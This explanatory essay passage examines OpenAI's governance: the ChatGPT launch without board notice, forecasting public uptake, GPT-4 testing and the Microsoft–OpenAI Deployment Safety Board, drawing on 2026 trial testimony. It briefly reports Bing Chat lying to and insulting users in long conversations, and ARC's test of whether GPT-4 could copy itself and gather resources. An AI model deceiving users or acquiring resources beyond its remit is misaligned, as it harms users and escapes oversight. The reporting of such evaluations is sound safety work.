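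McCauley's evidence was less specific. In 2019 she had commented on a draft of the GPT-2 announcement, so OpenAI had involved an outside director before a release at least once. By 2026 she was one of Altman's critics. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, Musk's lawyer told Altman that she had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman answered that he was not aware of it "in those words". That accusation is too broad to establish how McCauley heard about ChatGPT. The case that she was not told, like the case for D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd, depends largely on Toner's "we" and Zilis's "entire board".

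### OpenAI's replies and the verdict

Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the 2023 upheaval, and his fellow director Larry Summers answered Toner in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that its underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. Their reply defends the decision not to treat the launch as a major event, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that the board had no notice.

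Altman said in court that he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the board but had not been trying to deceive it. He also accepted that trust between them had broken down. Even if he did not intend to deceive the board, he could still have left six directors uninformed. Brockman's "prediction error" makes an innocent explanation more plausible, since executives who expected little from ChatGPT had little reason to hide it. He told Stratechery that he saw no direct causal link between ChatGPT's success and the crisis of 2023.

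OpenAI also called Jeremy Kolter, a director and AI safety researcher, who testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he had no experience of how executives treated directors in 2022.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide who was right about ChatGPT. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal. A verdict on the merits might not have settled the matter either, because his claims were about breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A company can respect every condition attached to a donation while keeping its directors badly informed, or do the reverse.

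### Should the board have known?

If Altman had sent the board a note on 29 November, he would have told the directors that OpenAI was about to offer a free chat window, that the underlying model had been available to developers since March, that staff expected perhaps 50,000 users, and that a much stronger model would follow in the spring. Few directors would have called an emergency meeting over this. A board that heard about every new interface would soon stop reading the notices, including the important ones.

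The defence is persuasive about capability, because eight months of API use had given OpenAI evidence about GPT-3.5, and ChatGPT gave a malicious programmer little that he could not already get. The extra training had also reduced harmful and untruthful answers, according to the launch post. If directors needed to hear only about new dangerous abilities, Altman could reasonably have decided not to tell them about this launch.

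The argument is much less persuasive about use. The experience since March came from people who had sought out an API, while ChatGPT was for everybody. OpenAI also knew that its forecast was a guess, because the staff were betting on the number of users. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they gave a 2% chance to a million users and otherwise expected 30,000. The expected number would be 0.02 × 1,000,000 + 0.98 × 30,000, or 49,400, and the unlikely case would contribute 20,000 of those. If harm rises in proportion to use, about 40% of the expected harm would come from an outcome that most of the staff had dismissed.

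The case for telling the board holds even if nobody foresaw ChatGPT's success. If executives tell directors only about launches they expect to matter, the directors will never hear about the ones executives underestimate, for which an outside view is most useful. A nonprofit board with a safety mission needs a test for when it must be told that does not rely on management's forecast. One such test is whether anyone can sign up for the product, which OpenAI could have checked on 29 November.

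Other facts available that day supported the same conclusion. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica after public ridicule. The team had given itself two weeks to find security holes, and OpenAI was raising money. If Brockman's memory is right, the launch was also the first practical step towards releasing GPT-4. A director would have wanted to know about that plan even if ChatGPT had attracted only 10,000 people and been forgotten within weeks.

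A rule that covers every broad release would include some trivial ones, but notifying the board takes so little effort that a few unnecessary notices would not have mattered much. Requiring the board's approval would be much harder to defend, because the directors would have had the same mistaken forecast as the executives and would probably have agreed to the launch. They could more usefully have asked what OpenAI would do if the forecast was wrong by a factor of 20. OpenAI had already used a waiting list for GPT-3. It could have capped new accounts for ChatGPT, watched how the first 50,000 people used it, and then decided whether to admit more. Instead, overloaded servers limited access according to traffic, regardless of any safety problems.

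Altman should have told the outside directors, though the omission is weak evidence that he meant to deceive them. The evidence would be stronger if he had regularly briefed them on smaller products but not this one. Toner's remark that she was used to hearing little suggests a more ordinary failure, in which nobody at OpenAI had decided what the board needed to know. That was hardly more reassuring for the directors, and Toner testified that the episode led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

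## Why public uptake is hard to forecast

Most of the OpenAI staff who guessed how many people would use ChatGPT guessed far too low, even though they knew what it could do. Much the same model had caused little public excitement when OpenAI offered it only through the API, so its abilities were a poor guide to demand. Developers can predict some of a model's test scores before they finish training it, but those scores don't measure how quickly people will recommend a product to one another.

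Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer when ChatGPT launched, later said in CCW Digital's *OpenAI's CTO Breaks Down the Top 3 Unexpected Outcomes of ChatGPT's Launch* that predicting a model's performance statistically was very different from seeing it solve hard problems in the real world. She was also surprised by how quickly the technology entered the economy.

### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often describe the spread of a new product with an equation that Frank Bass introduced in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

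dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, and M is the number who eventually will, so M − N is the number yet to adopt. dN/dt is the number of new adopters per day or per year. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt without any influence from earlier adopters, for example because they saw an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence others to adopt. That influence grows with N/M, the share of the eventual market that has already adopted.

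When people adopt a product mainly by imitating others, growth starts slowly, speeds up as users attract other users, and slows as fewer potential users remain. The number of new users per day peaks when about half of the eventual users have joined.

Forecasts of public uptake are very sensitive to the growth rate. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users. If that number grows by 30% a day, it will reach about 138,000 after ten days and 1.9 million after twenty. If it grows by 60% a day, it will reach about 1.1 million after ten days and 121 million after twenty, which is about eight times and 64 times as many. An error in the starting number matters much less, because starting with half the true number of users only halves the forecast.

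Past products offer little help in choosing the rate. For consumer durables, the goods Bass studied, q is typically about 0.38 a year. Growth of 30% a day implies a q of about 0.26 a day, which is roughly 250 times as fast.

A developer can measure the growth rate soon after launch, but early growth contains almost no information about M. For example, two products might each have 10,000 users and a q of 0.3 a day. With p ignored, the equation predicts 2,970 new users a day for a product that will eventually have a million users, and 3,000 for one that will eventually have a billion. The difference is only 30 people a day, and chance alone would typically move the daily count by about 55.

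*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that a forecaster who relies only on adoption data needs to observe on the order of M^(2/3) adopters before estimating the market's size, M, with any accuracy. For a market of a billion, that is about a million people. When a product grows by a steady percentage, getting from one user to a million takes two-thirds as long as getting from one to a billion, so where imitation drives adoption, the forecaster has to wait until about two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adopters. By this rule, OpenAI might have been able to tell from the first 50,000 accounts whether ChatGPT's market was a million people or far more, but not whether it was 100 million or a billion.

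The result assumes the Bass model is correct, which is never exactly true. But when Baek and colleagues fitted the model to Amazon products, using reviews as a stand-in for purchases, the errors in their estimates of M closely followed the theory. They found the same difficulty with a related model of epidemics. Two-thirds of the way to the peak of a flu season, about half of their forecasts of the peak were still wrong by more than 50%. When they gave the model the true size of the outbreak, almost 90% of the forecasts came within 50%.

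Forecasters could therefore estimate M from something other than early adoption, such as the history of a similar product, but the accuracy of the forecast would then depend on how comparable the two products are.

The basic Bass model also leaves out much that matters for risk. It assumes that people adopt a product once and never stop using it or switch to a competitor, and it does not account for how often they use it.

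### The Music Lab experiment

The Bass equation always gives the same curve for the same p, q and M. In a real market, chance determines who adopts first, and later users may copy them. Nobody can launch ChatGPT twice to measure how much this matters, but *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports a similar experiment with songs.

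Researchers built a website, Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by bands almost nobody had heard of. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part in two successive experiments, most of them recruited from a website popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. The researchers randomly assigned 20% of them to an independent group, whose members saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each experiment, they divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people. These participants could also see how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song.

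All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, and random assignment made their members alike. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should have won everywhere. The researchers used the independent group's choices to measure quality, since its members could not copy one another.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every one of the eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them ranked by popularity, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Comparing the two experiments is less secure than comparing groups within each one, because the participants changed (36% were female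 in the first and 74% in the second).

Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' shares of downloads were also the hardest to predict. If the same is true of AI products, a developer can use what it knows about its model to rule out some outcomes, such as a useless chatbot gaining a mass audience, but its forecasts will be least accurate for its strongest products.

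The findings about songs may not apply to chatbots. People choose a chatbot partly because it helps them with work, and its usefulness doesn't depend on what their friends think of it. The songs were also free and obscure, and the typical participant listened to one and downloaded none. But the researchers expected social influence to be far stronger outside the experiment, where advertising and the press add to it. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity rankings shown on the screen, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. An app store's chart, like the ranked list in the second experiment, shows people what others have chosen.

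### Launches after ChatGPT

| Case | What the developer expected | What happened | What it strained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app, January 2025 | No forecast on record | Top free app in Apple's US store about a week after launch | Website, logins and registration |
| Image generation in ChatGPT, March 2025 | Growth like that from an earlier image feature | Over 130 million users in a week | Chips, databases, file storage and sign-up |
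| ChatGPT's total audience, 2025 to 2026 | One billion weekly users by the end of 2025 | About seven months late | Confidence in spending plans |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek's free assistant passed ChatGPT in Apple's American app store on 27 January 2025. That day its website had its longest outages in about 90 days, Reuters (2025) reported, and the company limited new registrations. DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", according to AFP's *Chinese AI DeepSeek says hit by large-scale cyberattack* (2025). Demand may also have contributed, since real users and hostile requests overload the same servers. The case shows how suddenly an app can become popular, but without a forecast from DeepSeek it can't show how badly the company misjudged demand.

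OpenAI's image generator is better evidence because the company had a well-informed forecast. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and OpenAI had more than two years of records on how they behaved. It could also compare the new generator with DALL-E 3, which it had added to ChatGPT in October 2023. Orosz interviewed two of OpenAI's engineering leaders for *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (2025) and reports that the team expected growth similar to DALL-E 3's. ChatGPT's head of engineering, Sulman Choudhry, called the launch "orders of magnitude larger than anything we've seen so far". So inexperience can't fully explain the low guesses of 2022.

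The new feature was good at redrawing photographs in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. People shared the results, which advertised the product to everyone who saw them. The feature became especially popular in India, where celebrities joined in. Morris (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* that ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour on 31 March. In 2022, it had taken five days to gain that many.

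OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that over 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week. Orosz gives a different measure, 100 million new sign-ups, which is harder to believe. It would require an average of almost 600,000 sign-ups an hour throughout the week, and Altman thought a single hour with a million was worth announcing.

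Demand for ChatGPT's image generator was so high that Altman said it was "melting" OpenAI's GPUs, the chips that run its models, and the company temporarily limited how many images people could make (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*). Engineers rebuilt the image system over a few days and nights so that free users' requests could wait in a queue. ChatGPT stayed online, but Altman warned that the capacity shortage could delay other products, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*.

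OpenAI's expectations have also been too high. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was only then approaching that number. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), The Information attributed the slower growth in late 2025 to competition and a backlash against GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. GPT-5 therefore seems to have drawn less new use than OpenAI had hoped, although the target covered ChatGPT as a whole and nobody has published a forecast for GPT-5 alone.

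The miss was small compared with the error in 2022. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and Altman had earlier put the figure at 800 million. If the December figure was between the two, OpenAI missed its target by 10% to 20%. A target may also be deliberately ambitious, so missing one is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than losing a bet.

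Extending the trend gave a poor forecast even for ChatGPT, an established product. Its weekly audience grew by an average of about 7% a month from February 2025 to February 2026. At that rate it would have gone from 900 million to a billion by mid-April, but in late July it was still just short of a billion.

Overestimating the number of users mainly costs the developer money. The missed goals, for example, led to worries inside OpenAI about whether it could afford its spending on computing. If a developer expects too few users, the public can also be harmed, because a developer that expects 50,000 people will prepare its safeguards and support staff for only that many.

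### The launches nobody remembers

ChatGPT and the image generator are famous partly because they surprised people, so judging by these two cases exaggerates how often forecasts fail. OpenAI made at least five other releases in March 2025, including a new model, voice tools for developers and a feature that let ChatGPT edit code on Apple computers. Choudhry said the company had handled dozens of launches in the previous several months. If its staff correctly predicted modest use for most of them, nobody had a reason to write about it.

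However, a good average record would not be very reassuring. If two launches in a hundred attract enormous audiences, someone who always predicts modest use will be right 98% of the time but miss the two launches that matter most. A developer needs to know how often use of its products greatly exceeds its forecasts, and it can only find out by writing down a forecast before every launch, including routine ones, and checking them all later.

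Hindsight also makes successes look easier to predict than they were. Salganik and colleagues point out that people who copy one another end up agreeing, so the winner looks like the obvious favourite. In another world, the participants would have agreed just as firmly on a different song. OpenAI's earlier chatbot had attracted almost no interest, yet it is easy to say now that a free chatbot was bound to succeed.

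### What a developer can do

Because forecasts are hard to improve, a developer can limit the damage from a bad one. It can admit people from a waiting list, cap how much each person uses the product, try it in one market first, or commit to a review once the product reaches a set number of users.

A waiting list would have been the most useful of these for ChatGPT. If OpenAI had admitted 50,000 people and demand had been the same, 950,000 would have been in the queue after five days. OpenAI would have known that its forecast was wrong while it could still decide whom to let in. But the queue might have grown more slowly than the real audience did, because fewer users would have shown ChatGPT to their friends. The first people admitted would also have been enthusiasts, so OpenAI would have learned little about a mass audience.

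A cap on each person's use would have caught much less. It would have reduced server load and might have drawn attention to people who talked to ChatGPT all day, as two early testers did, but it would not have limited the number of users. OpenAI's 2025 limits on image generation had the same weakness, since they protected its chips without keeping anyone out.

How much a trial launch reveals depends on the market the developer chooses. A trial in Japan would probably have revealed the demand for ChatGPT, since Japanese users crashed the site within hours. A trial of the image generator that left out India would have missed one of the places where it spread fastest. Music Lab suggests that a product can fail in one market and succeed in an identical one, so low uptake in a trial proves little, whichever market the developer chooses. Several trials would be better, but they wouldn't be independent,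 because people in different countries see the same screenshots.

Developers can also test demand by releasing to paying customers first, as OpenAI did with image generation. It planned to give free users access later the same day, but demand from subscribers was overwhelming, so it postponed the free version and began introducing it gradually on 27 March. OpenAI could tell from this that its forecast was too low, but not by how much, and traffic rose sharply again once free users had access.

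OpenAI tested ChatGPT on about 50 friends and relatives, too few to serve as a trial market. If five of them used it every day, the true share of daily users among similar people could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 22%. The Verge reports that Nick Turley, who led the product, emailed every tester daily, which may have prompted some of the use. OpenAI could have learned more by letting testers invite anyone they liked and counting the invitations. That would have measured imitation, which Baek and colleagues found much easier to estimate than the size of the market.

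Before ChatGPT's launch, Turley expected to go home for the holidays and look at the results afterwards. A review trigger set at 50,000 users would have gone off on the first or second day, since ChatGPT gained an average of 50,000 users every six hours on its way to a million. Fedus remembers the team realising the day after the launch how big it was, so they would have learned little from the trigger. But it could have required them to respond, for example by informing the board.

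Reviews take time, so the number of users that triggers one has to be well below the number that worries the developer. During a five-day review, an audience growing by 30% a day almost quadruples, and one growing by 60% a day becomes more than ten times as large. A developer that wants to decide before it has a million users should start the review at 100,000 or fewer, or stop accepting new accounts until the review is over.

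A developer also has to define "user" in advance, as do lawmakers who attach duties to user numbers. ChatGPT's mobile app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to PYMNTS. On 31 July OpenAI announced a billion "active users" across all its products, including its programming tool Codex. Two days earlier, ChatGPT's weekly audience had still been slightly below a billion. Depending on which count the company had chosen, a threshold of a billion users could have been reached in May or at the end of July at the earliest.

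## GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI's leaders expected little from ChatGPT, but they knew months before GPT-4's public release that it would be significant. They spent seven months testing it and brought in outside experts. They also submitted it to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft showed a version of GPT-4 to users in India before the safety board had approved it. OpenAI's chief technology officer later testified that Altman had wrongly told her another model could skip the safety board's review.

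### From training to release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside testers that month, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 experts took part, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023.

The experts had access to early versions with few safeguards and later versions whose safeguards were still being developed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) pointed out that most researchers who had tried to get dangerous information out of ChatGPT were using the public version, which OpenAI had trained with safety in mind. An early version reveals more about capability, because refusals hide what a model can do. OpenAI did not focus on the rawest version, which only predicted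 the next word, because the experts had struggled to get revealing behaviour out of it.

The early version of GPT-4 gave more detailed guidance on illegal activities than earlier models, and it was better at finding websites that sold illegal goods and at planning attacks. It was not vastly better at hacking than its predecessors, though it might lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack, such as tricking people into giving up passwords. OpenAI admitted that its testers were mostly highly educated people with ties to Western, English-speaking countries, and that it had probably given more weight to the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

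The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. It then examined whether the model could start with a little money and a rented server, earn more money, and set up further copies. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of this. The conclusion was uncertain because ARC could not train the model further for the task and did not test the final version, which had some relevant improvements.

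Before launch, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and built classifiers to help staff enforce its rules. ChatGPT had given OpenAI practice at running a public service, and also provided data that OpenAI used to reduce the number of false answers from GPT-4. On OpenAI's own tests, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at keeping to information the user had supplied. OpenAI still called its safeguards "limited" and, in some cases, "brittle".

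OpenAI's staff red-teamed the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. The late date is less worrying because they had already tested similar versions. But if they had found a serious new problem that day, they would have had little time to fix it without postponing the launch.

OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might affect the race between AI developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months, or launching with less publicity, would slow the race. OpenAI did not wait, and it had some reason to doubt that less publicity would help, since it had just launched ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview".

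Altman tried to lower expectations in public. He said people who expected GPT-4 to be artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities, were "begging to be disappointed", in remarks that Fortune (2023) quoted the day after the launch. This is consistent with Brockman's recollection that OpenAI's leaders knew GPT-4 would change the world, because a model can be important even if it falls far short of human ability.

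### What OpenAI could predict from smaller models

OpenAI could not afford to train a model as large as GPT-4 several times to see what worked, so it trained much smaller models in the same way and used their results to predict GPT-4's.

The main quantity it predicted was loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next, averaged over a long text. The loss on a word is one bit if the model gave that word a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave one quarter. Perplexity, the measure sceptics cited against GPT-2, expresses the same thing on another scale.

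Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute increases. OpenAI used this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the training compute. Researchers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to their small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. No amount of compute would remove the loss c, since nobody can predict every word a person will write.

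Suppose a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1, with compute measured in multiples of one small run. The small run would have a loss of 3. A run with 100 times the compute would have a loss of about 2.26, and one with 10,000 times the compute about 1.80.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a real forecast across a similar gap in compute, based on models that used no more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and it was highly accurate. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

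OpenAI could tell from this that the training was working, but it learned almost nothing about danger, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one word in a million comes from instructions for growing a pathogen, and a model's loss on those words falls from five bits to one. The average loss would fall by only 0.000004 bits. Nobody would notice the change, even though the model had become much better at predicting the instructions. A model that can predict the instructions still might not be able to help a novice carry them out.

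OpenAI came closer to predicting a skill with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It used models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and found that, approximately:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts in which a model solves a problem, and α and k are positive numbers fitted to the small models' results. Under this formula the pass rate rises smoothly with compute, but a skill can still seem to appear suddenly. If k were 0.2, for example, a problem that a small model solved in 1% of its attempts would have a pass rate of about 31% in a model with a thousand times the compute.

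OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's coding performance before the model's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A developer can use it to predict improvement in abilities its smaller models already show a little, but not the appearance of entirely new ones, which it would most like to predict.

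Some abilities did not follow the trend. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, which suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better.

GPT-4's exam results were uneven. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On the writing part of an American graduate admissions test, the two models scored the same. In one school mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36. OpenAI found that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from the first stage of training, so it probably had a model that could pass the bar exam several months before the public knew.

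Researchers at Anthropic had argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) that developers can predict a model's overall loss well but often can't predict when a specific ability will appear. One of their examples was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

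Part of the difficulty comes from how tests are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 10% and its strongest wrong answer 12% gets the question wrong. A larger model that gives the right answer 15% gets the question right if its strongest wrong answer is at 14%, but not if it is at 16%. So a researcher who can predict the probability of the right answer still has to predict the probabilities of the wrong ones.

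Later work has tried to predict performance on tasks more directly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses models trained with less compute to predict how often the model trained with the most compute will solve a problem when it has several attempts. This is closer to how people use models for mathematics or programming than a multiple-choice test is. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounts for how much information the prompt contains, since a model may do better with more examples or background.

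These methods are useful for planning, but they only predict scores on tasks already chosen. A developer without a good test for a dangerous skill can't use them to predict how well a model will perform it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to register predictions for more abilities before large training runs, and called this important for safety. But it still needed chemists and security specialists to find out what GPT-4 could do in their fields.

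### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to decide whether to release models like GPT-4. Microsoft (2023) said in its response to the British government's AI Safety Summit that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them to.

The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. Staff then prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The documents could include red-teaming results and tests by outsiders. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own separate review of the safeguards in each finished product.

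The design was sensible because the joint board could assess a model's capabilities, while Microsoft's review could assess how people could use them in a particular product. The joint board also gave OpenAI a say in what Microsoft did with OpenAI's models. This mattered because Microsoft had its own reasons to hurry: it wanted to put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, and compete with Google.

Microsoft did not say who sat on the Deployment Safety Board, how it voted or what the thresholds were. It also did not explain who decided that a model had crossed a threshold and needed a review. Accounts of later disputes refer to the board's "approval", which suggests that a launch needed its consent. Outsiders can't tell whether one company could outvote the other, or whether an executive could overrule the board.

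### The test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI from 2021 to 2024, described the episode in court in May 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee, not from Altman. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception and toxicity*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the employee told one of the independent directors after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test.

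Altman may also have given the directors wrong information about the safety board's decisions. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. It also says that Altman failed to tell the directors about the test in India. This isn't independent support for the Journal's report, because both accounts come from the Journal's reporting. Campbell's sworn testimony is better evidence that the test took place without review, though it doesn't establish what Altman knew.

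In June 2024 Microsoft told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. It then corrected itself and said that some small tests had included answers from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had approved those tests only afterwards. The corrected account is compatible with Microsoft's October 2023 statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4, because the board did review the model, though only after some people in India had used it.

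Campbell said the model did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She was probably right about the risk. The test was limited, Microsoft could switch it off, and nothing in OpenAI's later testing suggests that an early GPT-4 could have caused a catastrophe through a search engine.

Microsoft's chatbot test in India may have produced evidence that a safety review could have used. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a preview of Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and within days users found that it could insult and lie to them in long conversations. Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called "Sidney" in India in November 2022 and that it already had similar problems. The "Sidney"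 conversations may not all have come from GPT-4. But if Microsoft had collected the complaints and taken them to the safety board, the board could have asked it to limit conversation length before the February preview.

OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing because it might take time to make the model's answers less strange and inaccurate, but Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft later said that experts from several fields had red-teamed Bing Chat many times before the preview. The Indian users held ordinary conversations, often without trying to make the chatbot fail. The strange behaviour tended to appear in long conversations, so a red team that concentrates on short, hostile prompts could easily miss it.

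### Murati and the legal advice

OpenAI was under pressure to move quickly too. On 30 September 2022, weeks after GPT-4 finished training, Mira Murati wrote Altman a list of complaints about how he managed the company. She described OpenAI's approach as "do-everything and do it fast", as quoted in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She also wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in Altman's view, it didn't matter how OpenAI got there.

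In a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. To be safe, she made sure that the board reviewed the model.

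Court reports of Murati's testimony call the model only a new model, or one of OpenAI's GPT models. Windows Central's summary of the Journal's reporting describes a very similar dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 announced in November 2023. It mentions a screenshot, supposedly from Murati's Slack account, in which Altman indicated that the legal team thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review by the joint board. OpenAI's lead lawyer disagreed with that account. The Decoder also connects the Journal's claim that Altman gave incorrect information with the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. Murati was probably talking about the same dispute.

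Altman's reported answer was more general. When Musk's lawyer asked him about claims that he had repeatedly lied to colleagues, he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). That answer defends his character but doesn't explain where he got his understanding of the legal advice. He could have misunderstood Kwon or relied on an earlier conversation. Murati could also have been wrong about what Altman knew when he made the statement.

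Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she was hardly a neutral witness. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used her testimony, along with that of Sutskever and Toner, to attack Altman's credibility. But she also criticised Musk. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says that she recalled him "creating chaos" among executives. Her criticism of Altman was also qualified. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that when asked whether she had found him candid and truthful by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always".

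Her conduct in 2023 complicates her story. She gave Sutskever material for his complaint to the directors about Altman, but after they dismissed Altman she was the first person to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. She told the court that her criticism was "completely management related", so she may have thought Altman an unreliable manager and still preferred him to the collapse of the company. Her conduct gives little reason to doubt that she went to Kwon and got a different answer.

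### Who decides that a launch needs review?

A review body can only stop a launch if someone correctly decides that the launch needs its review. In India, Microsoft ran the test without approval, so the safety board could not assess it beforehand. In the dispute Murati described, a model nearly went without board review because an executive believed, or said he believed, that it was exempt. The quality of the board's reviews made no difference in either case.

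Suppose a safety board would catch 80% of serious problems in the launches it reviews, but only 70% of launches with serious problems reach it. The board would catch 56% of all serious problems. Improving the reviews to catch 90% would raise the total to 63%. Getting 90% of the launches with serious problems to the board instead would raise it to 72%. The gain from the second change could be larger in practice, because the launches that miss review are unlikely to be a random sample. Executives have the most reason to argue for an exemption when they are in a hurry, which is also when staff have had the least time to test.

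There is a reasonable argument for exemptions. A search company runs many small experiments, and a developer may update a model every few weeks, so the board would delay ordinary work if it fully reviewed every change. GPT-4 Turbo was also a new version of a model the board had already reviewed, so a lawyer could have argued in good faith that another review was unnecessary.

But the people who want to launch a model should not decide whether it is exempt from review. OpenAI and Microsoft could have required staff to send the safety board a brief notice whenever new weights were about to reach anyone outside the companies, and let the board decide whether to hold a full review. This requirement would have covered the Indian test, which Microsoft regarded as a small experiment, and GPT-4 Turbo, regardless of what the lawyers thought. The board could also have received any legal advice in favour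 of an exemption in writing, so that nobody had to rely on an executive's summary.

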